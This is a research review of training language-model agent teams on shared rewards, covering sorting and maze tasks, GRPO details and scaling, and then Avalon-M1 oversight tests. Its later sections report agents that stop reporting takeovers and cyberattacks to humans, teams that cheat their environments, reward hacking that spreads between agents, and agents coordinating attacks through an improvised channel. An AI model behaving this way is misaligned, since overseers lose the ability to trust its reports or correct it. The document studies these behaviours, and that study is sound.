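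The trainer compares eight team attempts at each problem, as in the coder–tester example. It averages over each team's tokens before averaging over teams, so a team doesn't gain influence by writing more tokens.

The token penalty is small, but GRPO magnifies its effect once a team usually wins. If all eight attempts succeed, four using 2% of the token allowance and four using 4%, the rewards are 0.995 and 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. If one attempt had failed, the seven successful ones would all have advantages close to +0.38, however many tokens they used. The pressure to save tokens is therefore strong only once the team rarely fails.

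### Sorting numbers that only one agent has

In the first task, each agent receives a whole number from 1 to 99, written in English, and the team must return all the numbers in ascending order. If the four numbers are 5, 26, 5 and 78, the answer is 5, 5, 26, 78. The team succeeds if any agent submits the complete list. Sorting is easy, but at least one agent must first get all the numbers. No agent can do this alone, so best-of-N cannot help.

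Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, in teams of four. Training lasted 200 updates, with 256 team attempts per update. They then tested the team six times on each of 32 new problems.

| Training | Success on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Shared reward | 93.2% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% |

All three trained versions collected the same number of attempts. Imitation makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including redundant messages, and gives a lucky win as much weight as an efficient one. It does not use failed attempts.

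Training on the shared reward led each agent to broadcast its number once. Early in training, about half of the teams contained an agent that never sent its number, and most of the other teams exchanged direct messages. Teams then switched to broadcasts, which they often repeated. By the end, about 80% of teams used exactly one broadcast per agent.

The attempts that GRPO compared show why this happened. During the first 100 updates, teams that used one broadcast per agent succeeded 30 percentage points more often than teams that relied on direct messages, on the same problem and with the same version of the weights. Teams with a silent agent succeeded 13 points less often. Single broadcasts therefore tended to get positive advantages even while they were rare. In the second 100 updates, they led direct messages by 7 points and repeated broadcasts by 2 or 3. The token penalty probably caused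 much of the remaining change. Judging by the published efficiency figures, teams went from using about a third of their token allowance to about 3%.

Agents also stopped reasoning at length before sharing anything. The median length of their first stretch of reasoning fell from at least 700 words to 65, and the share of agents that read their messages before sending their own number fell from 20% to 0.4%.

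The agents' broadcast came from their prompt, which explained that they had to share their numbers and included an example in which an agent broadcasts that its private number is forty-two and asks for the others. Late in training, 23% of messages still contained the example's request, word for word. When agents misstated their own number, they wrote "forty-two" a quarter of the time. The two control teams had the same example in their prompts but never settled on one broadcast each, so the shared reward made the agents use the broadcast regularly.

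In 71% of the remaining failures, an agent had received every number but wrote one down incorrectly. Early in training, the most common cause of failure was that an agent never sent a message.

Hugging Face's tutorial *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) repeats the sorting experiment with four agents and the same model. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tutorial, gives the results. Success during training rose from 6.6% to 82.3% in 75 updates, and the trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems. A smaller run of 50 updates reached 60.9%. The repeat experiment is useful support because Jha and colleagues trained each version only once.

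By the end of the longer run, broadcasts had risen from 2.4 to 5.7 per team, but only 18% of teams used exactly one per agent, and the average team still used about 8,000 tokens, or 22% of its allowance. The agents had learned to share their numbers reliably but not yet efficiently, which is the order one would expect from the reward. Even so, training saved a lot of computation compared with retrying. Before training, eight team attempts at each problem solved 37.5% of problems and took about 103,000 tokens, 13 times as many as one attempt by the trained team.

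### Why individual rewards taught silence

With individual rewards, an agent is rewarded only if its own list is correct. Sending its number helps its teammates with their lists but doesn't help with its own. All four agents would do better if everyone shared, yet each can leave the sharing to the others, as in a public goods problem.

In the first 50 updates, under all three training methods, an agent that never sent a message was 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to submit a correct list than one that did, but its team was about 4 points less likely to succeed. Individual rewards therefore encourage agents to stay silent, while a shared reward discourages it. Under individual rewards, the share of agents that read before sending rose to 48%, and in the second half of training, 74% of failed teams had a member that never sent a message.

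Very little of this looks like deliberate free-riding. Only 1% of the silent agents' stretches of reasoning mentioned reward or credit, and in 47% of the stretches the agent was still planning to send its number. Many of these agents had been interrupted. If a teammate's message arrived during an agent's long first stretch of reasoning, the agent turned to its inbox and often never sent its number. Near the end of training, 54% of interrupted agents stayed silent, compared with 16% of the rest.

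The interruptions also make it less clear that staying silent raises an agent's reward. An interrupted agent has received a message, so silent agents may have been right more often because they had more of the numbers, and sending their own might not have lowered their reward. GRPO reinforces whatever tends to accompany a higher reward, whether or not it caused that reward, and here that was silence.

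A shared reward encourages an agent to contribute only if the team does worse without its contribution. In the planner–reasoner teams, the shared reward allowed one agent to fall silent because the planner could often solve the problem alone. In the sorting task, a team with one silent agent can still win, because that agent can collect the other numbers and submit the full list. But its teammates can't complete the list without guessing, so only one agent is in a position to win instead of four. If two agents stay silent, no agent can complete the list without guessing.

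### Searching a maze

Any agent can solve the second task alone. Every agent starts at the same place in its own copy of a maze. At each junction, three doors lead into corridors ten moves long, and after three junctions the corridors end in 27 final rooms, one of which is the exit. The shortest route takes 30 moves and a complete search takes up to 780, usually more than a single agent can make with 8,192 tokens. The team succeeds as soon as one agent reaches the exit.

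Agents can help by saying which branch they are searching and which ones were empty. This matters because the software lists the doors in the same order for everyone, so agents with the same weights tend to pick the same door.

Jha and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 updates to imitate scripted explorers in smaller mazes. The scripts claimed branches, reported empty ones and read one another's messages. The agents for best-of-four learned from matching scripts without messages. They then trained alone on the same problems as the teams, with the same number of agent attempts per update. The table shows how four agents did before and after reinforcement learning.

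| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Messages, individual reward | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| Shared reward, no messages | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Best-of-four, agents trained alone | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| s³ without demonstrations | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Best-of-four without demonstrations | 12.0 | 15.1 |

After training, s³ led best-of-four by 9.4 points. It already led by 3.1 points after the demonstrations, and the lead grew because s³ then gained 4.7 points while best-of-four lost 1.6. The 9.4-point lead has a p-value of about 0.03, which doubles to 0.06 after correcting for the two comparisons in that set, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The test also accounts only for random variation between test attempts. We can't tell from six test seeds of one trained model how much a second training run would differ.

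Switching off messages lowered success by 19 points, but this overstates how much communication helps. The version without messages started from demonstrations in which explorers chose doors partly by what their teammates had claimed. Without those claims, its agents favoured the first door listed and did badly when the exit was behind the third. The agents trained alone spread almost evenly over the three doors just through randomness. Four of them beat the team without messages by 10 points, so they are a better guide to what a team can do without communication.

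The demonstrations supplied most of the skill. Without them, the s³ team ended at 13.5%, slightly below best-of-four. With them, reinforcement learning hardly changed how the agents communicated. They kept the scripts' two message templates throughout, one for claims and one for empty branches. All four agents announced a branch before reading anything, so 40% of these first claims duplicated a teammate's. Even after an agent had read a claim at its junction, it chose a different door only 58% of the time, while a random choice among three doors would differ 67% of the time. (Without any messages, agents with the same habits would probably overlap even more.)

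Another weakness was that some agents reported that a branch was empty after searching less than half of it, and 13% of those branches contained the exit. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. Training reduced the share of teams that read a false report only slightly, from 12% to 10%, a change close to the margin of error.

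Individual rewards worked as well as the shared reward in the maze. Jha and colleagues attribute this to teammates' reports, which help each agent find the exit. That explains why an agent would read messages, but not why it would send them. The search ends when one agent gets out and only that agent earns anything, so a helpful report can let a teammate earn the reward instead. More likely, the demonstrations had already taught the agents to report, and 200 small updates weren't enough to undo the habit. The result is therefore weak evidence that individual rewards would sustain cooperation in longer training.

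### Learning from attempts that are already out of date

Some team attempts take much longer than others, and waiting for all of them would leave processors idle. In s³, the agents therefore keep making new attempts while the trainer updates the weights. The trainer discards any attempt made more than four updates earlier. If a server fault spoils an attempt, the trainer discards and repeats the whole group of eight, so that a crash doesn't count as a failure.

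Xie and colleagues found that outdated attempts can badly damage a team whose agents learn one after another. The agents in s³ share weights and all change at once, so errors don't build up from agent to agent within a round, though they can still build up from one update to the next. In the maze experiments, the agents also generated text with a lower-precision copy of the weights, which shifts the probabilities slightly even when the copy is current.

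Marek and Ryabinin (2026) explain how such small mismatches grow in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose compression makes a model produce some word 52% of the time when the trainer's weights give it 50%, and every attempt earns the same positive reward, so there is nothing to learn. The updates still push the word's probability towards 52%, because it turns up more often than the trainer's weights predict. The trainer then sends out the new weights, compression adds another two points, and the probability rises again.

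In general, if $s$ is the direction that makes the next token more likely, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s] + \text{Cov}(R, s),$$

with all averages taken over text from the model that made the attempts. The covariance is the useful part, since it links tokens to rewards. The other term is drift. It vanishes if the two models are identical, because $\mathbb{E}[s]$ is then zero. GRPO's baseline reduces drift but doesn't remove it. Advantages average zero over all attempts at a maze, but once an agent has entered the branch with the exit, its average advantage is positive, and drift affects everything it writes from there on.

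The usual remedy is again reweighting, here with a separate probability ratio for each token, but rare tokens can have enormous ratios. In the maze experiments, the trainer ignored tokens whose ratio fell outside 0.2 to 5. Leaving tokens out brings back some of the drift, so the trainer also used Marek and Ryabinin's correction, score centering, which subtracts the average weighted direction over the tokens the model might have written at that point. It estimated this average from 32 random draws for each token. The sorting experiments used a similar limit on the ratios and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but no score centering.

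Marek and Ryabinin tested their correction on single models of up to 30 billion weights. It matched or beat ratio-based corrections when the copy was heavily compressed, and combining the two worked best when the attempts were out of date. Jha and colleagues didn't publish a run without the correction, so it is unclear how much their teams needed it.

### From four agents to sixteen

Every s³ team had four agents during training. Jha and colleagues then tested the same weights in teams of one to sixteen, keeping the token allowance per agent fixed. The results therefore concern team size at deployment, not whether larger teams are harder to train.

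| Agents | Sorting: success of s³ | Maze: lead of s³ over best-of-N, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | −8.3 |
| 2 | – | +4.7 |
| 4 | 93% | +9.4 |
| 6 | about 85% | +7.3 |
| 8 | 55% | +0.5 |
| 12 | about 18% | −1.6 |
| 16 | low for all methods | 0.0 |

Jha and colleagues report in their abstract that teams twice the training size solve over 25 times as many coordination problems as the strongest baseline, but in the main text they put it at more than twenty. The success rates can be worked out from the gaps they published. With eight agents, each method made 192 attempts at sorting, and s³ solved 105 more than individual reward and 101 more than imitation. The only counts that fit both gaps and a ratio above 25 are 105 successes for s³ (54.7%), four for imitation (2.1%) and none for individual reward. The ratio is so large mainly because imitation had almost stopped working, and two more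 successes for imitation would have cut it to 17.5. The success rate of s³ had itself fallen by 38 percentage points.

Some decline is unavoidable if sharing is at all unreliable. Suppose each number reaches a given agent with probability $q$, which requires the sender to send it and the recipient to read it and record it correctly. If these transfers are independent, the agent gets all the other numbers with probability

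$$q^{N-1}.$$

With $q = 0.95$, this is 86% for four agents, 70% for eight and 46% for sixteen. The team needs only one agent with a complete list, so the team's chance can be higher, but at most $Nq^{N-1}$. That limit stays above 100% until a team has about 90 agents, so it is of little use for teams of sixteen. The agents' chances also aren't independent, because if one agent never broadcasts, none of its teammates can complete the list from messages.

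Measured success fell much faster than a constant $q$ would predict. If the team's 93% success with four agents is $q^3$, then $q$ is about 0.977, and success should be 85% with eight agents and 77% with twelve. The actual figures were 55% and 18%, so the agents must have become less reliable as the team grew.

One possible reason is that they had learned a rule that suited teams of four. Any given teammate has either sent its number or not, so an agent with three teammates can face $2^3 = 8$ different situations, while one with fifteen can face 32,768. Waiting for every teammate on the list works at any team size, but answering after three messages works just as well in training and fails with a fifth agent. Agents also have more chances to miscopy a number when the list is longer, and miscopying was already the main cause of failure in teams of four. Running out of context is a less likely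 explanation, because fifteen short broadcasts take up only a small part of it.

In the maze, the lead instead disappeared because independent agents left little room for improvement. More searchers help even if they never communicate. Best-of-four already succeeded 80% of the time, and if every attempt had the same chance of success, eight independent agents would succeed about 96% of the time. Communication still reduced the number of agents needed, since four s³ agents did nearly as well as six independent ones, and six nearly as well as eight. The lead at six agents remained significant after correction, although the correction didn't account for the researchers testing seven team sizes. An s³ agent working alone did 8 points worse than one trained alone, so some of its skill depended on having teammates.

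A team's advantage has more room to grow on harder tasks. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of untrained Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, with a shared log and no roles, on the 25 public puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Three agents that communicated solved 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for best-of-three. Five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for best-of-five. It took 13 independent agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five. Of the two team sizes tested, the larger had the larger advantage, but the advantage came from only a few of the games.

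When one of the ARC agents cleared a level, that proved its idea worked, and the others could safely build on it. Maze explorers had no such check on a teammate's claim that a branch was empty. ARC agents that communicated also did worse than independent ones at first, until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens, nearly 50 times the total allowed to an agent in the maze.

Jha and colleagues tried only two tasks and two small models, and they didn't train any team of eight or sixteen. In the sorting task, such a team might have trouble learning. Four untrained agents succeeded in 1.6% of attempts, and sixteen would succeed far less often, so almost every group of eight attempts would contain only failures and provide no training signal. Noise from teammates would matter only once some attempts succeeded. Training in fours avoids this problem, and the resulting policy still worked well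 with six agents and succeeded about half the time with eight. Continuing to train it in teams of eight would show whether the agents could learn a rule that works for larger teams.

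## What else the shared reward taught: cooperation and reporting to humans in Avalon-M1

Training on a shared reward may also change how agents behave in situations they never met in training. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tested for such changes in Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion weights trained on a shared reward to fill every position in an organisation in which one agent hires up to eight specialists. The researchers tested ten checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the 200 training steps, on cooperation games and human oversight scenarios, with 30 runs per checkpoint. The earliest checkpoint came from step 50, so the tests don't show how the model behaved before this training began.

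Agents became more helpful on the training tasks. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of team attempts early in training and in almost 60% near the end. The games test whether this willingness to help carries over to groups with other rules.

### Public goods and the stag hunt

In the public goods game, each agent decides how much of its endowment to put into a pool that benefits the whole group. Average contributions rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and returned to 50–53% at the last three checkpoints. When the game included a punishment stage, agents contributed 94–97% at every checkpoint.

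Agents at every checkpoint contributed generously at the start of the game, but those from later checkpoints often stopped by the end. Nobody contributed in the final round in 23% of runs at step 100, compared with 71% from step 150 onwards. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that human contributions also typically start fairly high and decline as the game goes on. It reports that reasoning models free-ride in these games too, so more practice at reasoning might have been enough to cause the fall in contributions after step 100, even without the shared reward.

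In the stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a hare, which is worth a guaranteed 4 tokens, and a stag, which is worth more but only if at least six agents choose it. Over training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

If each agent had chosen the stag independently with probability 0.56, at least six of the eight would have done so in 24% of rounds, or 0.71 rounds out of three. The real groups reached six twice as often, so most agents must have chosen the stag in some rounds and few in others. Groups may give up on the stag after a failed round. After a round in which only four agents had chosen it, some picked the hare, reasoning that six agents were unlikely ever to choose the stag.

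### Cautious, but not simply selfish

Suppose an agent expects each of the other seven to choose either option with equal probability. The probability that at least five of them choose the stag is then 29/128, or 23%. If a failed hunt yields nothing, a successful one would have to yield almost 18 tokens for the stag to be worth more on average than a guaranteed 4.

An agent with the same doubts that cared only about the group's total would still choose the stag. In 16% of cases exactly five others choose it, and one more hunter then wins the prize for all six. This makes the stag better for the group whenever it pays more than about 3.8 tokens, which it always does, because the game is only a stag hunt if the stag pays more than 4. The agents that chose the hare therefore put a safe payoff for themselves ahead of the group's expected total.

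Zarov and colleagues argue, partly from the agents' stated reasoning, that the model did not become more self-interested. The share of agents that mentioned self-interest fell from 30% at step 50 to 18–25% at the end, while the share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to nearly 100%. This is weak evidence, since an agent that prefers a guaranteed 4 tokens is considering its own payoff whether or not it says so.

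The results of the game between rival teams are ambiguous too. Agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team, or pay into a pool that benefited all eight agents. Spending against the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% around step 150, then rose to 10–12%. The fall could reflect selfishness rather than cooperation, because a selfish agent would also stop wasting tokens on a rival. The share of tokens that agents kept rose from 20% to about half, and the pool for everyone never received more than 1%.

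A game about self-sacrifice gives better evidence against simple selfishness. A crew of eight is running out of air, and the other six can survive only if two leave and die. Enough agents left in 298 of the 300 runs, which purely selfish agents would not have done. Unnecessary deaths also fell during training, from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. In both failed runs, which came at step 200, most of the agents picked by lot declined to go and nobody else volunteered. Two random failures would fall on the same checkpoint about 10% of the time, so this may not be a trend.

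In a fifth game, agents shared a stock of fish. They asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable amount at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It lasted where the rules enforced it or where it brought a benefit within the game, and it faded where it depended on trusting others. This conclusion fits the public goods game and the stag hunt well, but it fits the sacrifices less well because an agent that leaves the crew gets nothing in return.

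### Agents that refuse but don't report

The oversight scenarios are based on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, used an improvised message board to coordinate an attack on another company. OpenAI believes this kind of improvised communication began as a carry-over from training with an official collaboration tool, so training agents to work together may have had side effects in that case too.

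In the takeover scenario, agents can override a human committee's control or take their concerns to an independent inspector. In the cyberattack scenario, agents face test tasks they can't solve, and their peers press them to join an attack on a model-hosting service to get credit anyway. The agents can alert the team that runs the tests. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers have to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report and whether to tell the regulator.

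| Scenario | What the figures count | Step 50 | Lowest | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Runs with a report | 100% | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Cyberattack | Runs with a report | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Whistleblowing | Engineers who reported | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

The agents' refusal rates hardly changed during training. None of the 2,400 agents in the takeover runs removed the committee's control, although roughly 90% or more considered it at every checkpoint. No agent joined the cyberattack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. Agents often told their teammates that they were refusing, but by the later checkpoints almost none of them told a human about the takeover or the attack.

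Thirty runs are enough to establish the two collapses. With 23 reports in 30 runs, the true rate at step 50 of the cyberattack scenario was probably between 59% and 88%. Where there were no reports in 30 runs, the true rate was probably below about 11%. The whistleblowing series is less clear, because reporting reached its low at steps 165–170, was back at 68% by step 190 and then fell to 53%. The difference between its first and last checkpoints could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$).

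The whistleblowing figures also count individual engineers, whereas the figures for the other two scenarios count whole runs. Even if each engineer reports 37% of the time, three engineers acting independently would give the regulator at least one report 75% of the time. In the other two scenarios, a run counted if any agent made a report, and that almost never happened.

In the cyberattack series, the peers who pressed for the attack all ran the step-150 checkpoint up to step 180. From step 186, they ran whichever checkpoint the researchers were testing. This change can't explain the fall in reporting, because reporting had already dropped to 0–3% by step 150. It might explain why agents later considered alerting the test team less often. At least one agent considered it in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, 90% at the first two checkpoints after the switch, and 70% at step 200.

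At step 100, contributions to the public good were at their highest, but reports in the takeover scenario had already collapsed and reports in the cyberattack scenario were down to 20%. A general loss of concern for others would have lowered contributions as well.

### A missing reward or a hidden cost

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they say their experiments can't isolate the cause. But a missing reward doesn't make a behaviour rarer by itself. If attempts with and without a report score equally well, the advantages cancel out on average, as they did for the idle reasoner's blank replies. For reporting to decline, it has to lower the score, for example by using up time before a deadline, or the model has to learn a broader habit, such as taking every problem to its colleagues.

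The hypothesis also has to explain why reporting to the regulator recovered without any new reward, and why refusal held up even though the training presumably didn't reward it either. Refusal may have held up better because it takes no extra steps, while an agent that reports has to stop its work, find the right channel and write to someone outside the team.

Objecting to a teammate's conduct may have reduced the team's reward more directly. The organisations often found ways to cheat during training, and Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes across 114 sets of training tasks. In one audit of a coding environment, 24 of 66 attempts fetched the project's code or its official fix from the internet. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05. If an agent had talked its team out of doing this, the whole team would probably have received a lower reward, and the optimiser would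 have made such objections rarer. This is a conjecture about Avalon-M1, but a simpler experiment shows that the mechanism can work.

In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) trained small neural networks on a team reward for every completed task, safe or unsafe. Any agent that witnessed a task could stop it by reporting it, but the whole team, including that agent, then lost the reward. The agents learned to stay silent. An auditor then began to penalize agents at random for not reporting unsafe tasks.

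Even if the fines make reporting the best policy, agents with shared weights may not learn it. Suppose four agents witness an unsafe task worth 1, and staying silent costs them 1.5 in expected fines between them. If each stays silent with probability $p$, the team's expected reward is

$$J(p) = p^4 - 1.5p.$$

The team gets 0 if its agents always report and −0.5 if they never do, so reporting is better. But if silent agents each start to report 1% of the time, they stop the task in about 4% of attempts, because any one of the four can stop it. The team loses 0.04 in reward and saves only 0.015 in fines, so training pushes the agents back towards silence. They learn to report only if $p$ starts below about 0.72.

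With the same audit budget in each setup, agents that shared a single network learned to report unsafe tasks and complete safe ones in 0 of 48 runs. When agents that witnessed the same task had separate networks, they learned this in 9 of 48 runs. When all the agents shared both one network and one random draw, so that they always reported or stayed silent together, they learned it in all 48 runs.

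These agents each made a single decision and could not exchange messages, so the numbers don't transfer to Avalon-M1. But reporting is probably also hard to train there if the agents start out silent. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward external reporting in future training. In the cyberattack scenario, none of the 90 runs from step 186 onwards contained a report, so a reward introduced at that stage would have had almost nothing to reinforce. It would be better to introduce the reward early, while agents still report.

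Zarov and colleagues also did not test whether the shared reward caused the decline in reporting, because they had too little computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for the same amount of time. A single agent's reporting might have declined just as much, since earlier work they cite found that single agents report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex or offer more alternatives to reporting. They trained Avalon-M1-Mini only once, and a second run might not have repeated the collapses or the recovery.

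### Cheating that spreads without team training

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from teammates even when their weights never change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of which used the same OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and was told not to write code just to get past the tests. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

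Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, where each could read the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Team size alone made little difference. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

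Vaid used released models and didn't train any of them as a team. Their developers may have done so before release, since OpenAI says it trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool. But Llama 3.1 8B also cheated more after seeing a cheat accepted, and it dates from 2024, before nearly all the work on team training. So copying a teammate's cheat doesn't seem to depend on team training.

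If a line in a shared record can raise cheating from 4% to 94% with the same weights, different messages from teammates could also change what the tested agents consider. That makes the late change in the cyberattack scenario harder to dismiss. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to keep the teammates' behaviour fixed across checkpoints.

Other agents do report problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which an agent gives up some of its reward to discover a hidden danger and warn another agent. Two of the four frontier models tested, Muse and Opus, performed about as well as the game allows. These were warnings within a team or reports about a task, so they don't show whether the same models would go to an outside authority.

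The timing of a warning also mattered. When a cheat was unmarked in the record, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them in the chat. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning. In a team that is still training, an accepted cheat would raise the shared reward, so the optimiser would reinforce cheating in every agent that took part. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter training data this way would cause lasting misbehaviour.
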